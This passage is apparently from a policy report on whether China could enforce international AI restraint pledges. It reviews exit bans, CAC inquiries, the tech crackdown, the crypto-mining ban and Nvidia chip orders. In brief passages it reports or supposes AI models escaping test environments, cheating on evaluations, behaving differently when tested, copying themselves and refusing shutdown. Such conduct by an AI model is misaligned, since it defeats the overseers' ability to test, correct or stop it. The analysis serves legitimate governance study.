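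Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, shows how far this power can extend. Two Chinese nationals founded it in Beijing and later moved its headquarters to Singapore, partly to get around American limits on investment in Chinese AI, according to *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (Prior, 2026). In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion. Beijing investigated and demanded that Meta unwind the purchase. During the investigation, the authorities barred two co-founders from leaving China, the Financial Times reported.

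By then the company was based in Singapore and its buyer in California, so Chinese regulators had no chatbot licence to withhold, but they had leverage over two founders who were in China. A Chinese lab that moved abroad to escape a compute cap would be vulnerable in the same way, at least until its key people and their families had left too.

Beijing then moved to limit American investment in sensitive technology firms, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. The NDRC is the obvious agency to approve such investments because it runs the existing reviews. Limiting American investment is better suited to keeping technology in China than to slowing labs down. Chinese companies and state funds provided much of DeepSeek's new money this year, so threatening to block American investors would put little pressure on it.

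### Passports

According to the same Bloomberg report, from May 2026, government agencies had begun requiring top AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad. Beijing has long required this of nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state firms, but extending it to private firms was unusual. Officials choose people for their importance to the country, not just their seniority, and those affected include founders, researchers and executives. Some AI engineers already had to report their travel plans, but they didn't always need permission. According to Prior, the technology news site The Information reported that DeepSeek had asked some staff to hand in their passports.

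In September China extended the restrictions to the spouses and children of certain executives in AI and chipmaking, who now need permission to leave the country even for short trips, Bloomberg reported on the 28th. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the report, adds that officials plan to lengthen the list over time. Nearly all of this comes from anonymous sources, and the number of people covered is unknown. But the reports are consistent with one another, and neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek responded to Bloomberg's questions in May.

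These approvals seem to work through private notice to the people concerned, but the State Council, China's cabinet, published its exit rules in July. The rules took effect on 15 September (AFP, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, The New Indian Express, 2026). They allow exit bans on people who endanger "industrial or technological security" or who break the rules on importing and exporting technology. Anyone who breaks the law while abroad can be banned from leaving for six months to three years, counted from the day they return.

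Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP that officials can define these offences vaguely and adjust them easily, so outsiders will learn what the rules mean only from cases. That vagueness would help Beijing enforce a restraint pledge. Without amending any rules, officials could argue that an engineer who takes a training project overseas during a pause is endangering technological security.

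### The inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot

The CAC also investigates companies whose services are already running. According to InternetUA's summary of a Gizmodo report, in September 2026 it was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' questions to Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic. It had summoned the heads of several leading labs before focusing on these two. This account is second-hand and mentions no penalty.

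The inquiry followed a report by Anthropic, which claimed that rivals had fed conversations between their own chatbots and users into Claude. Anthropic counted more than 23 million requests from Moonshot between May and July, and 12.1 million from DeepSeek in 14 days of July. It found names, email addresses and corporate information from hundreds of users in the requests. Anthropic competes with both companies and had already accused them in February of copying its models, so its figures need independent confirmation. The CAC evidently took the claim seriously, since it called people in.

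The CAC was reportedly concerned that Chinese users' data had gone to a foreign company. Chinese privacy law restricts such transfers, so the CAC could act without any AI rule. Both companies run public chatbots under its supervision, yet the inquiry began only after a foreign competitor had published the evidence. The CAC may have known earlier and kept quiet, but if it didn't know, it had missed millions of requests a week to a foreign model. A training run inside a lab's own data centre would be harder for it to detect.

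### Which pledges could Beijing enforce tomorrow?

| Power | Incident reporting | Pre-release testing | Cap on training compute | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of public services (CAC) | Could make reporting a condition of approval | Works now for services in mainland China | Does not reach training | Can hold back new products but not training |
| Inspections and inquiries (CAC) | Work now when users or their data are involved | Can catch services that never filed | Officials can ask questions, but labs have no legal limit to break | Officials can summon founders and press them to stop |
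| Review of foreign investment (NDRC) | Little use | Little use | Can stop a lab from escaping through a foreign buyer | Can stop a lab from escaping through a foreign buyer |
| Travel approval and exit bans | Keep people available for questioning | Put personal pressure on a founder | Make it hard to move a team abroad | Make it hard to move a team abroad |

Beijing could begin with incident reporting. Since November 2025, Chinese companies that run networks have generally had four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident to the authorities. The rule would probably apply if a lab's model broke into another company's systems during training, even if the model had never been on sale. It would probably not apply if the model tried and failed to get out of its test environment, because no network would have been harmed. A pledge that covers near misses would therefore need a new reporting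 duty. The leadership could decide to pass a lab's report on to Washington without any new rule.

The CAC already has test accounts, a list of approved models and the power to keep a product off the market, so it could add questions about hacking or biological weapons to its next round of pre-release tests. It would need new rules to cover models that companies launch abroad, publish as weights, sell only to businesses or never release.

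A compute cap would have to be built almost from scratch. No published rule limits training compute, requires a lab to declare a large run or sets out how inspectors should measure one. The CAC can ask where training data came from, but the Measures don't mention the number of chips. Beijing would have to choose a threshold, assign an agency to enforce it and get reports from the companies that run data centres.

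A pause also lacks a legal basis, but Beijing could impose one informally. There are few leading labs, officials know their founders, and some founders need permission to travel abroad. The authorities could call the founders in and tell them to stop. Whether all the labs would obey, and for how long, depends on how Chinese firms have responded to such orders before.

New rules can take effect within months. The Interim Measures took effect four months after their first draft, and the exit rules about two months after their release. Setting up an office that can check a training run would take longer than writing the regulation. An informal order would be faster than a regulation, but foreign governments would have no text, list of companies or stated penalty to examine, and officials could issue and withdraw it quietly.

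The CAC would not act as a check on a state-directed breach, because it shares its staff and leadership with the office of the Party's cyberspace commission.

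## Do Chinese firms obey when Beijing tells them to stop?

Large Chinese companies usually obey a clear order from Beijing within days, at least when compliance is easy to see. Beijing has had much less success stopping activities that thousands of people can carry on out of sight. It banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021, but China still has one of the largest crypto-mining industries in the world. AI training partly resembles both cases, because a few well-known companies do most of it, but they do it out of public view.

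### The technology crackdown of 2020 to 2022

Ant Group, the payments and lending company that grew out of Alibaba, planned to list its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020 and raise about $34 billion, which would have been the largest initial public offering ever. On 24 October Jack Ma, who controlled Ant, complained in a speech that China's financial regulators were stifling innovation. Regulators summoned him on 2 November, the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing the next day, and Ant halted the Hong Kong listing within hours. By 2023 Ma had given up control, and a share buyback valued Ant at about $79 billion, a quarter of its 2020 valuation. The order was very expensive, but Ant could hardly have disobeyed it, since a company can't list on an exchange that refuses its shares.

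Didi, the ride-hailing company, had more room to disobey, and at first it did. The Wall Street Journal reported that the CAC had urged it to delay its New York listing while it checked its data security, but Didi went ahead on 30 June 2021 and raised $4.4 billion. Two days later the CAC opened a formal review and barred Didi from signing up new users. On 4 July it ordered app stores to remove the app, and they complied at once. Didi left the New York exchange the following June, with its shares more than 80% below the listing price, and then paid a fine of 8 billion yuan. It could not sign up new users again until January 2023.

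Didi ignored a hint but obeyed every formal order that followed. Its punishment presumably taught other founders to take hints seriously, which would help Beijing enforce a restraint pledge through private conversations.

The limits on children's gaming are a better test of whether an order changes behaviour, because Tencent, China's largest games company, reported the results. In August 2021 the government told games companies to let under-18s play only between 8 and 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Tencent, which already verified players' real names, reported that minors accounted for 0.7% of playing time on its Chinese games that September, down from 6.4% a year earlier. The rule cost Tencent little, because minors had brought in less than 5% of its games revenue in China.

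Tencent's figures count accounts that belong to minors, though, and a child can borrow a grandparent's phone. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (Zendle et al., 2023) studied an earlier, looser limit from 2019, using more than 7 billion hours of play, and found no credible fall in heavy gaming. The data did not separate children from adults, so the study can't rule out an effect on children, but it is a reason not to treat a company's compliance report as proof.

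Private tutoring followed a similar pattern. When Beijing banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects in July 2021, New Oriental, one of the biggest providers, closed that business and laid off 60,000 people. Many individual tutors carried on in private homes.

### Banning a kind of computing

Cryptocurrency mining resembles AI training more closely than any of these. Bitcoin mining is a guessing contest in which machines try trillions of numbers a second, and whoever finds one that fits the network's rule earns new bitcoins. The hashrate is the number of guesses per second, and one exahash per second (EH/s) is a billion billion of them. Mining chips can't train AI models, but a large mine, like an AI data centre, needs racks of specialised chips, cooling and a lot of cheap electricity.

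The State Council began ordering provinces to prepare to stop cryptocurrency mining in May 2021, according to Blockworks' *China Reemerges as Top Mining Hub a Year After Blanket Ban*. Provincial governments closed mines in June, and in September the NDRC and ten other agencies banned new projects nationwide and told existing mines to close.

China's ban on bitcoin mining doesn't explain the whole decline in the country's share of the world's hashrate. According to the best-known measurements, from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, that share had already fallen from about 75% in September 2019 to 46% by April 2021, before the crackdown (Rauchs 2021, *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*).

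| Period | China's share of world hashrate | Approximate EH/s | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 46% | 70 | Cambridge |
| July and August 2021 | 0% | 0 | Cambridge |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | 30 | Cambridge |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 40 | Cambridge |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 14.1% | 145 | Luxor |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 12.2% | 115 | Luxor |

In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), the researchers doubted that an industry of that size could come back in a month. The way they locate miners probably explains the apparent recovery. Most miners join pools, which combine their computing power and share the earnings. The centre collects the locations of members' internet addresses from a few pools and extrapolates to the whole world. These pools covered only 32% to 38% of the total hashrate, according to the centre's *Methodology*,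 and a miner in Sichuan who connects through a server in Germany appears to be in Germany. The centre's map showed 3% of the world's mining in Germany, where its researchers knew of no significant mines.

The centre's own numbers show that the zero for August was wrong. The world total rose by only about 16 EH/s between August and September, while China's reported total rose by 30. On these figures, the other countries together lost about 14 EH/s, even though Kazakhstan, one of the largest, was still growing. It is much more likely that at least that much mining had been in China all along and was counted as foreign in August. Alexander Neumüller, who led the project, said it was unclear how many Chinese miners had really unplugged that summer, according to The Block's *New data confirm that many Bitcoin miners kept operating in China*.

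Yet many Chinese miners did shut down. Analysts calculate the world's hashrate from how quickly the network produces new blocks of transactions, so miners can't distort it by using a foreign address. It fell to 57 EH/s on 27 June 2021, probably less than a third of its peak before the ban. Daily figures are noisy, but a drop that large means the crackdown did switch off most of China's mines for a time. Many of the machines then went abroad, and the world's hashrate had nearly recovered by December.

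The newest estimates come from Luxor, an American mining-services company. Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) explains that Luxor combines pool data with mining-machine sales and the use of the industry's software. This method differs from Cambridge's, so the table's drop from 21% to 14% may not be a real decline. In absolute terms, Luxor's figure for China is well above the 70 EH/s before the ban, although modern machines make more guesses with the same electricity.

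Enforcement does seem to have had some effect recently. China's hashrate fell by about a fifth between the end of 2025 and this summer. Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, credits the fall to police action in Xinjiang, the north-western region where much of the hidden mining takes place. Miner Weekly's *Bitcoin’s Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) had reported rumours of police raids there last autumn. Bitcoin's price has also halved since October 2025, which has driven miners out of business everywhere, but the United States' hashrate fell by only 11%, so the price alone probably doesn't explain China's decline.

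Five years after the ban, bitcoin miners in China still run at 115 EH/s. If their machines use 20 to 30 joules per trillion guesses, as much of the current equipment does, they draw between 2.3 and 3.5 gigawatts. That is the output of two or three large nuclear reactors, and enough to run well over a million H100s.

### How miners hid, and who let them

Miners hid their internet addresses, spread their machines over many small sites, and took electricity from sources outside the main grid, such as small hydroelectric dams, to keep power companies from spotting them. The Cambridge researchers think most miners prefer a nearby server because a distant one delays their results and can lose them a reward. As the initial shock faded, Chinese miners apparently felt safe enough to use local servers again.

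Local conditions helped the miners. Xinjiang produces more electricity than it can send to eastern cities, as do Sichuan's dams in the rainy season. A local official who lets a mine stay open gets income from power that would otherwise go unused, and he risks trouble only if Beijing checks. One miner told Reuters in November 2025 that Xinjiang's surplus power was the reason to mine there. Reuters also found that Canaan, a maker of mining machines, earned about 30% of its 2024 revenue in China, up from under 3% in 2022. Selling the machines is legal in China, even though mining with them is banned.

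The best-documented case of official protection is in Fuzhou, a city in Jiangxi province, and mostly predates the ban. Xiao Yi, who as Party secretary was the city's most powerful official and Beijing's chief representative there, began giving a mining company subsidies and a reliable electricity supply in 2017. He continued after Beijing started telling local governments in 2018 to steer miners out of business. The company used about a tenth of the city's electricity. According to Party investigators, Xiao had officials produce false reports to hide the mine. In 2023 a court sentenced him to life in prison for bribery and abuse of power.

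### What happened to the Nvidia chips

Beijing's most relevant orders to AI companies concern the chips they train on. Washington has restricted exports of Nvidia's best accelerators since 2022, but since 2025 Beijing has also restricted Chinese companies' purchases of chips that Washington allows. Beijing wants these companies to support Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei, and it worries about relying on American hardware.

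From about August 2025, Beijing effectively blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. In September, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip, according to the Financial Times. In December, Donald Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, which has about six times the performance of the H20. Chinese companies ordered more than two million H200s.

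Early in January 2026, officials asked companies to stop placing H200 orders because they feared that firms would stockpile the chips before the government had decided on its policy, Agarwal (2026) reported in *China asks tech companies to halt orders for Nvidia H200 AI chips*. A week later, officials summoned the companies and told them not to buy H200s unless necessary, while customs agents were told to keep the chips out. One person briefed on the orders told Reuters that the wording was so severe it was "basically a ban for now", according to Asia Financial's *China Puts Strict Curbs on Purchases of Nvidia’s H200 Chips*. Nobody defined "necessary", and The Decoder, in *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026), thought the vagueness was probably deliberate, since it let Beijing loosen the rule later.

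Beijing loosened its curbs on buying Nvidia H200 chips in July. It told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could apply for limited numbers if they stated how many they wanted and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The total might stay below 200,000. By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

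The best evidence that the order worked is a stockpile in Hong Kong. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* carries a Reuters report, citing two people, that about 600,000 H200s were waiting there in early November for permission to enter the mainland. They would be worth about $16 billion at January's price of about $27,000 each. Mainland sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan, or about $900,000, for a server with eight H200s, roughly four times what Nvidia charges for the chips inside. Buyers would not pay that much if the order were easy to get around.

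Customs officers deserve much of the credit, though. The stockpile shows that Beijing can stop large shipments at its border, which is easier than keeping a company from using chips it already owns. Companies also had an alternative in Nvidia's weaker RTX Pro 5500 chips. In September the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which oversees the electronics industry, asked ByteDance and Alibaba how many they planned to buy, according to *China may let ByteDance, Alibaba buy new Nvidia chips* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). Within weeks those two and Tencent had ordered more than three million.

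### Defying Beijing or defying Washington?

Chip smuggling, which news reports often cite as evidence that Chinese companies ignore the rules, mostly breaks American rules. A company that breaks an American export rule may be doing exactly what Beijing wants. The quality of the evidence in each case also matters.

| What happened | Evidence | Does it defy Washington? | Does it defy Beijing? |
|---|---|---|---|
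| Several large internet companies each imported about 10,000 H200s | Unnamed sources, in several consistent reports | No, the US licenses such sales | No, Beijing approved them |
| Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research, bought H200s | The university's own procurement notices | Yes, it is on a US blacklist | Unclear |
| Shenzhen University bought three H100s | Procurement record | Yes, the US bans their export to China | Unclear |
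| Middlemen brought in small numbers of H200s by indirect routes | Three unnamed sources | Probably | Probably, since Beijing controls H200 imports |
| DeepSeek smuggled Nvidia chips on a large scale | Unconfirmed allegation | Yes, if true | Not shown |
| Companies rented Nvidia chips in foreign data centres | Unnamed sources, but the practice is common | Not under current rules | No sign of it |

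Northwestern Polytechnical University paid a local supplier 874,700 yuan for two H200s in October and rented access to Nvidia servers under five contracts this year, according to a Reuters review of 26 records that The Straits Times carried in November as *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*. The purchases were small, and the university posted them on its website, which suggests it wasn't hiding them from Beijing. Officials had also been discussing exemptions for university research since January, and the university belongs to MIIT, one of the ministries that handle chip purchases. *Chinese university bought advanced Nvidia chips despite US curbs*, from CNA, reports that the notices were no longer accessible a few weeks later, but by then the story had become embarrassing in Washington.

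Some of the other records don't prove that anyone broke a rule. Reuters found institutions buying or renting A800 and H800 chips, which Nvidia sold legally in China until October 2023, so those chips may be old stock.

The DeepSeek allegation came from The Information, citing unnamed sources, and Nvidia said at the time that it had seen no evidence for it. The evidence against sellers is stronger. In December 2025 US prosecutors announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. The pleas show that smuggling networks exist, but not that any Chinese lab defied Beijing by buying from one.

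Chinese firms can also use foreign data centres without disobeying Beijing. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that companies must keep most of their H200 allowance outside the mainland. In November, several Chinese firms were trying to reserve Nvidia capacity abroad and worried that Washington might stop them (The Business Times, *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*, 2026).

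The middlemen are the only ones in the table who likely defied Beijing, and Reuters' sources said the quantities were small. As far as is known, Chinese firms have mostly obeyed on chips. But smugglers hide their sales, so the true quantities could be larger.

### Why orders fail

Authority in China is more divided than it looks from abroad. Political scientists call the system "fragmented authoritarianism", after work by Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg in the 1980s, because ministries and provinces of similar rank can't command one another and have to bargain. In the case of cryptocurrency mining, the central bank saw a financial risk and the NDRC, the state planning agency, saw a waste of energy, but provinces with spare electricity wanted to sell it to miners. The NDRC put mining on a draft list of industries to eliminate in April 2019 and dropped it from the final version that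 autumn. The ban succeeded two years later, only after the State Council, which outranks them all, took it up.

Beijing also relies on local officials to carry out its orders, and it has long promoted them largely for economic growth. An official in a poor county who closes a mine loses revenue that year, and few people in Beijing will notice that he obeyed. AI offers officials much larger rewards, and cities are competing to attract labs and fill data centres. A mayor would therefore be reluctant to inspect a famous lab in his city.

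Chinese governments also often enforce rules only temporarily, through campaigns in which many agencies concentrate on one problem for several months and then move on. The technology crackdown ended this way. Investors had lost more than a trillion dollars on Chinese internet shares, growth was slowing, and in April 2022 the leadership promised to support the companies it had been punishing. Xi shook Jack Ma's hand at a televised meeting in February 2025. The H200 order lasted about six months in its strictest form before the government itself changed its mind.

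### Six labs are not ten thousand miners

Cryptocurrency mining may be a poor guide to AI. Each mining machine guesses on its own and sends only a few bytes to the pool, so an owner can put ten machines in a barn and ten more in the next valley. In AI training, thousands of accelerators have to exchange large amounts of data constantly, which is why developers put them in one building, or a few buildings with very fast links. There are also few leading labs, and a lab with a thousand employees, a public chatbot and hopes of a stock-market listing has far more to lose by disobeying than an anonymous miner.

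This argument is right about the leading labs today. It gets weaker as the limit gets stricter or lasts longer, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If only six companies could break a cap this year, sixty might be able to in a few years, including some in cities with an official like Xiao Yi. Engineers could also leave a lab that had stopped and start again elsewhere with rented chips.

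A more basic problem is that in all of these cases the central government wanted companies to obey, so the cases are evidence only about breaches by companies. A foreign government can't use them to predict how Beijing would behave if it wanted to break the pledge itself.

### What this implies for the four pledges

Pre-release testing is the easiest of the four to enforce, because a public release is as visible as a share listing or an app in a store. If Alibaba released an untested Qwen model, regulators would know the same day and could punish the company as they punished Didi.

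Local loyalties do the most damage to incident reporting, because it depends on people passing on bad news about themselves. After the 2003 SARS epidemic, Beijing built an online system that let hospitals report unusual infections directly to the national disease-control centre. But when a new coronavirus appeared in Wuhan in December 2019, hospitals deferred to local health officials, who kept cases out of the system, The New York Times reported in March 2020. A lab and its city government could hide an AI accident in the same way. Harsh punishment might make this worse, unless Beijing treated companies that reported promptly more leniently than those it caught.

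Beijing could probably enforce a cap on training compute that only very large clusters can reach. It has shown that it can hold back hundreds of thousands of imported accelerators, and the purchase applications give officials some idea of who wants chips and for what. Chips already in the country and chips made in Chinese factories are harder to control. The mining ban suggests that Beijing would close the large, obvious sites first and then struggle with smaller ones that local officials protect.

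If the top leadership ordered a pause, the labs would probably obey within days. Keeping them stopped would be harder. Beijing could watch six labs closely for six months, but over several years it would need permanent inspectors who don't answer to the cities where the labs are. It would also have to keep accepting the economic losses that led it to abandon the technology crackdown after about eighteen months.

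## Why might Beijing want to limit its own AI labs?

A pause that cost China money year after year would probably last only if the leadership wanted it for reasons of its own. The most plausible reason is regime security, the Party's interest in keeping its hold on power, as distinct from the security of the country. The argument has three steps:

1. The Party tries to control any technology or organisation that could weaken its hold on power.
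2. Advanced AI could become a technology that the Party can't control, and the labs that build it could become organisations that the Party can't control.
3. So the Party has its own reason to limit AI labs, whatever foreign governments do.

The Party fears things it can't control, which gives Beijing some reason of its own to limit its AI labs. If that reason were strong enough, foreign governments could worry less about checking whether Beijing kept a pledge. But the fear doesn't always lead the Party to set limits, and it gives the Party much less reason to limit AI that the state runs itself.

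The Party's habit of treating a wide range of issues as matters of political security is easy to document. Xi's national security doctrine, which dates from 2014, treats the Party's political security as the foundation of everything else. The doctrine has since spread to culture, the environment and most recently AI, according to *Guided Intelligence*, a report by Colville, Yang and colleagues for the China Media Project, a research group. When the CAC wrote rules for recommendation algorithms in 2022, it worried partly that personalised feeds could push the official top stories off people's screens, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Jack Ma's troubles began with a single speech. It is harder to show that the leadership sees advanced AI in the same way.

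### Which dangers do Chinese officials name?

Xi has said little in public about AI. His fullest early statement is an April 2025 speech to the Politburo, the Party's 24 top officials, at their first study session on the subject since 2018. According to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), he told them that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Only one of the summary's six paragraphs on the speech covers the risks, without naming any, and most of the others are about how China can "win superiority" in AI. Still, AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, treats Politburo study sessions as important signals of the leadership's priorities, so even one paragraph gives officials something to cite.

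Two months earlier, the central government had published a revised national emergency plan, which briefly mentions AI among the risks officials should monitor, alongside epidemics and cyberattacks.

The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which a standards committee under the CAC published in September 2025, goes into far more detail. Research labs, universities and companies including Alibaba and Huawei contributed to it, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). The framework lists nearly thirty risks. It warns that AI might suddenly become far more intelligent, acquire resources on its own and copy itself, "thereby creating risks of vying with humanity for control" (translated in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, Jiang, 2025). It also warns that terrorists could use models to design nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, that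 users could become emotionally dependent on chatbots, and that AI could upset conventional views on work, childbirth and education. It recommends circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

Some of this was already in the committee's first version in 2024, which mentioned AI developing self-awareness beyond human control, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* (2025). The fear therefore predates DeepSeek's success.

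Sheehan and Singer think the committee wrote the framework mainly for a Chinese audience, not to impress foreigners, although it did publish an official English translation. The committee released the framework during a domestic cybersecurity week, even though the UN General Assembly was meeting a week later, and it had already begun turning the first version into technical standards. That makes the text better evidence of what Chinese experts believe, but it is weaker evidence of Xi's own views.

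Framework 3.0 replaced the previous version on 14 September 2026, again under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The new version puts more emphasis on agents and robots. It also lists threats to ideological security, "cognitive warfare", and foreign export controls that cut off China's supplies, according to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a commentary on the Korean news site OhmyNews. The framework classes these export controls as a risk inherent in AI itself, so it treats an American chip ban as an AI safety problem.

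The July rules on human-like AI services are different because companies have to obey them. They cover chatbots that act as friends, partners or confidants. The December 2025 draft required providers to watch for signs of dependence, remind users to take a break after two hours, and bring in a human when someone talked about suicide. It also banned content that endangers national security. Regime security is one possible motive, since the Party may not like the influence of a chatbot that millions of people confide in. Concern for lonely people and teenagers explains most of these rules just as well, and California also has a law on companion chatbots.

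Xi was somewhat more specific in July 2026, when he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American non-profit that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, and it selected the most encouraging quotes it could find. But the Foreign Ministry has used similar language. Asked on 15 September about warnings from American AI researchers, spokesman Guo Jiakun called for stronger safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control". He added that Beijing gives equal weight to development and security, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Xi similarly called in Shenzhen for AI to remain under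 human control.

None of these statements specifies which humans should have control. Sheehan and Singer describe the underlying worry as AI escaping human "and therefore the party's" control. That is their interpretation, but it's hard to see how Chinese officials could mean human control that excluded the Party.

### Safety from what?

Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. A document on "AI *anquan*" can cover anything from a chatbot's remarks about Taiwan to a machine that won't shut down. "Controllable" is also ambiguous. The summary of Xi's April 2025 speech uses it both for AI that people can keep in check and for chips and software that China can make without foreign suppliers.

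The government has been much firmer about politics than about dangerous abilities. Sheehan and Singer found that China's binding AI rules mainly reflect a desire to control politically sensitive content, with privacy, discrimination and jobs playing a smaller part. The passages on runaway AI appear in voluntary frameworks. Geopolitical Monitor argues more bluntly that when officials ask for AI that is "safe, reliable, and controllable", they mostly want models that promote socialist values and don't encourage subversion.

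Tests of the models support the sceptics. Colville and colleagues tested systems from ten companies, some Chinese and some building on Chinese models, and found that none was completely free of "information guidance", the Party's term for steering public opinion. Yet several Chinese models gave out dangerous information more readily in English than in Chinese, as one would expect if developers mainly prepare for a Chinese regulator's tests. Geopolitical Monitor cites a study, done soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, in which the model failed to block a single harmful prompt. The same model refused to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. That study is nearly two years old, and DeepSeek may have improved since.

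Political control and technical control overlap. A model that gave perfect answers in the CAC's test account and then behaved differently once it had millions of users would defeat the censors, and it would also be the kind of deceptive system that safety researchers worry about. According to OhmyNews, Framework 3.0 includes case studies of models that cheated on evaluations and refused orders to shut down. Censors therefore have a good reason to care whether a model behaves honestly in tests, but much less reason to care how powerful an obedient model is.

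The Party may also be getting more comfortable with AI. In November 2025 the Politburo held a study session on controlling the internet, summarised in Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session* (2025). The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research centre that translated the summary, concluded that Xi seems to see AI as more of a help than a threat to the Party's control online. The Carnegie researchers suggest this may be partly because a chatbot answers one person at a time, so a forbidden answer doesn't spread the way a viral post does. If officials now share this view, they have less reason to restrict chatbots than they did in 2023.

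### Tighter when strong, looser when behind

Chinese AI policy has moved in a cycle since 2017, according to a Carnegie study. Beijing loosens its control over the industry when it feels behind and tightens it when it feels strong.

| Period | How Beijing saw its AI industry | The economy | What Beijing did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Steady growth of about 6.5% a year | Spent heavily and made few rules |
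| 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the United States, or ahead in areas such as facial recognition | 8.4% growth in 2021 | Punished technology companies and regulated algorithms and deepfakes |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after the launch of ChatGPT | 3.1% growth in 2022, then youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Softened its chatbot rules and put off a general AI law |
| Since early 2025 | Strong again, after DeepSeek's R1 | Weak | Mixed |

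This cycle undermines the claim that Beijing would limit its labs regardless of what foreigners did. The Party still feared uncontrolled speech when regulators softened their chatbot rules in 2023, but an American product had made acting on that fear too damaging.

Zhang Linghan, a leading Chinese scholar of AI law, titled her analysis of the change "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", a phrase that Party officials often use. They have reason to believe it, because the Party's claim to rule depends heavily on growth and national strength. A *People's Daily* editorial that Colville and colleagues cite blames China's historical weakness on turning away from the latest technology. Regime security is therefore also a reason to lift limits on the labs when a rival pulls ahead.

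The cycle is only a rough guide because it rests on a handful of turns in less than a decade. Growth and confidence in AI rose and fell together until 2025, so nobody can tell from this record which mattered more. The crackdown of 2020 to 2022 also coincided with the Party's hundredth anniversary and Xi's campaign against inequality, and it mainly targeted companies in payments, shopping and transport.

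The two factors have recently diverged, and the Carnegie researchers, writing in 2025, did not know which would matter more. Since then Beijing has tightened its control over people and capital by restricting engineers' travel and making Meta give up Manus. Before that, officials in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, had reportedly started screening the company's potential investors and had told headhunters to stop approaching its staff. But Beijing has not limited how capable a model may be, and it has bought a stake in DeepSeek and let the labs have some Nvidia chips. It seems to be protecting DeepSeek as a valuable asset, since a government that feared the company was becoming too powerful would hardly shield it from headhunters.

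The cycle means that the timing of a restraint pledge matters. Beijing would find a limit easiest to keep while its labs were roughly level with America's, and hardest if an American company made another leap like ChatGPT. A pause that left Chinese labs a year behind would be under pressure from the start. American officials insist on staying ahead, so they would be most likely to offer that kind of pause.

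### Would the Party rather build it itself?

Even if the Party fears independent labs, it could replace them. It has done something similar with the army. Mao said that the Party must command the gun, and the People's Liberation Army still answers to the Party, not to the state. The Party put political officers in the units and spent more on weapons, and never kept its soldiers weak out of fear that the army would become independent.

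A leadership that thought the same way about AI might hold back the private labs and build the most powerful models in a government institute, with staff it trusted. A restraint pledge would give Beijing a respectable reason to hold back the private labs. Foreigners who saw officials summon founders and stop training runs would learn only that Beijing was preventing breaches by firms, though they might conclude that it was sincere. The enforcement would look much the same whether or not the state was directing a breach of its own.

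There is some evidence that Beijing thinks in these terms. In April 2025, Xi told the Politburo to use the "new structure for leveraging national capabilities", an updated version of the approach that concentrated the country's resources on building its atomic bomb and first satellite. But an expert in DigiChina's *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI*, a Stanford-based forum, argued that after ChatGPT appeared, Beijing tried to give companies across the country better access to computing power and data "instead of placing key resources behind handpicked AGI champions". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means roughly AI that matches humans across most intellectual work. The forum took place in 2025, so it can't settle what Beijing has done since, and claims that a secret state project already exists need to be judged on separate evidence.

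Whether Beijing wants to limit its own AI work depends a lot on whether the Party is more afraid of powerful companies or of AI itself. If it mainly fears the companies, it can solve the problem by moving the work into a state laboratory. That would not make the AI safer, because a model that copies itself and resists being shut down is just as dangerous in a military data centre as in DeepSeek's. So only the fear of AI itself gives Beijing a reason to restrain state laboratories too.

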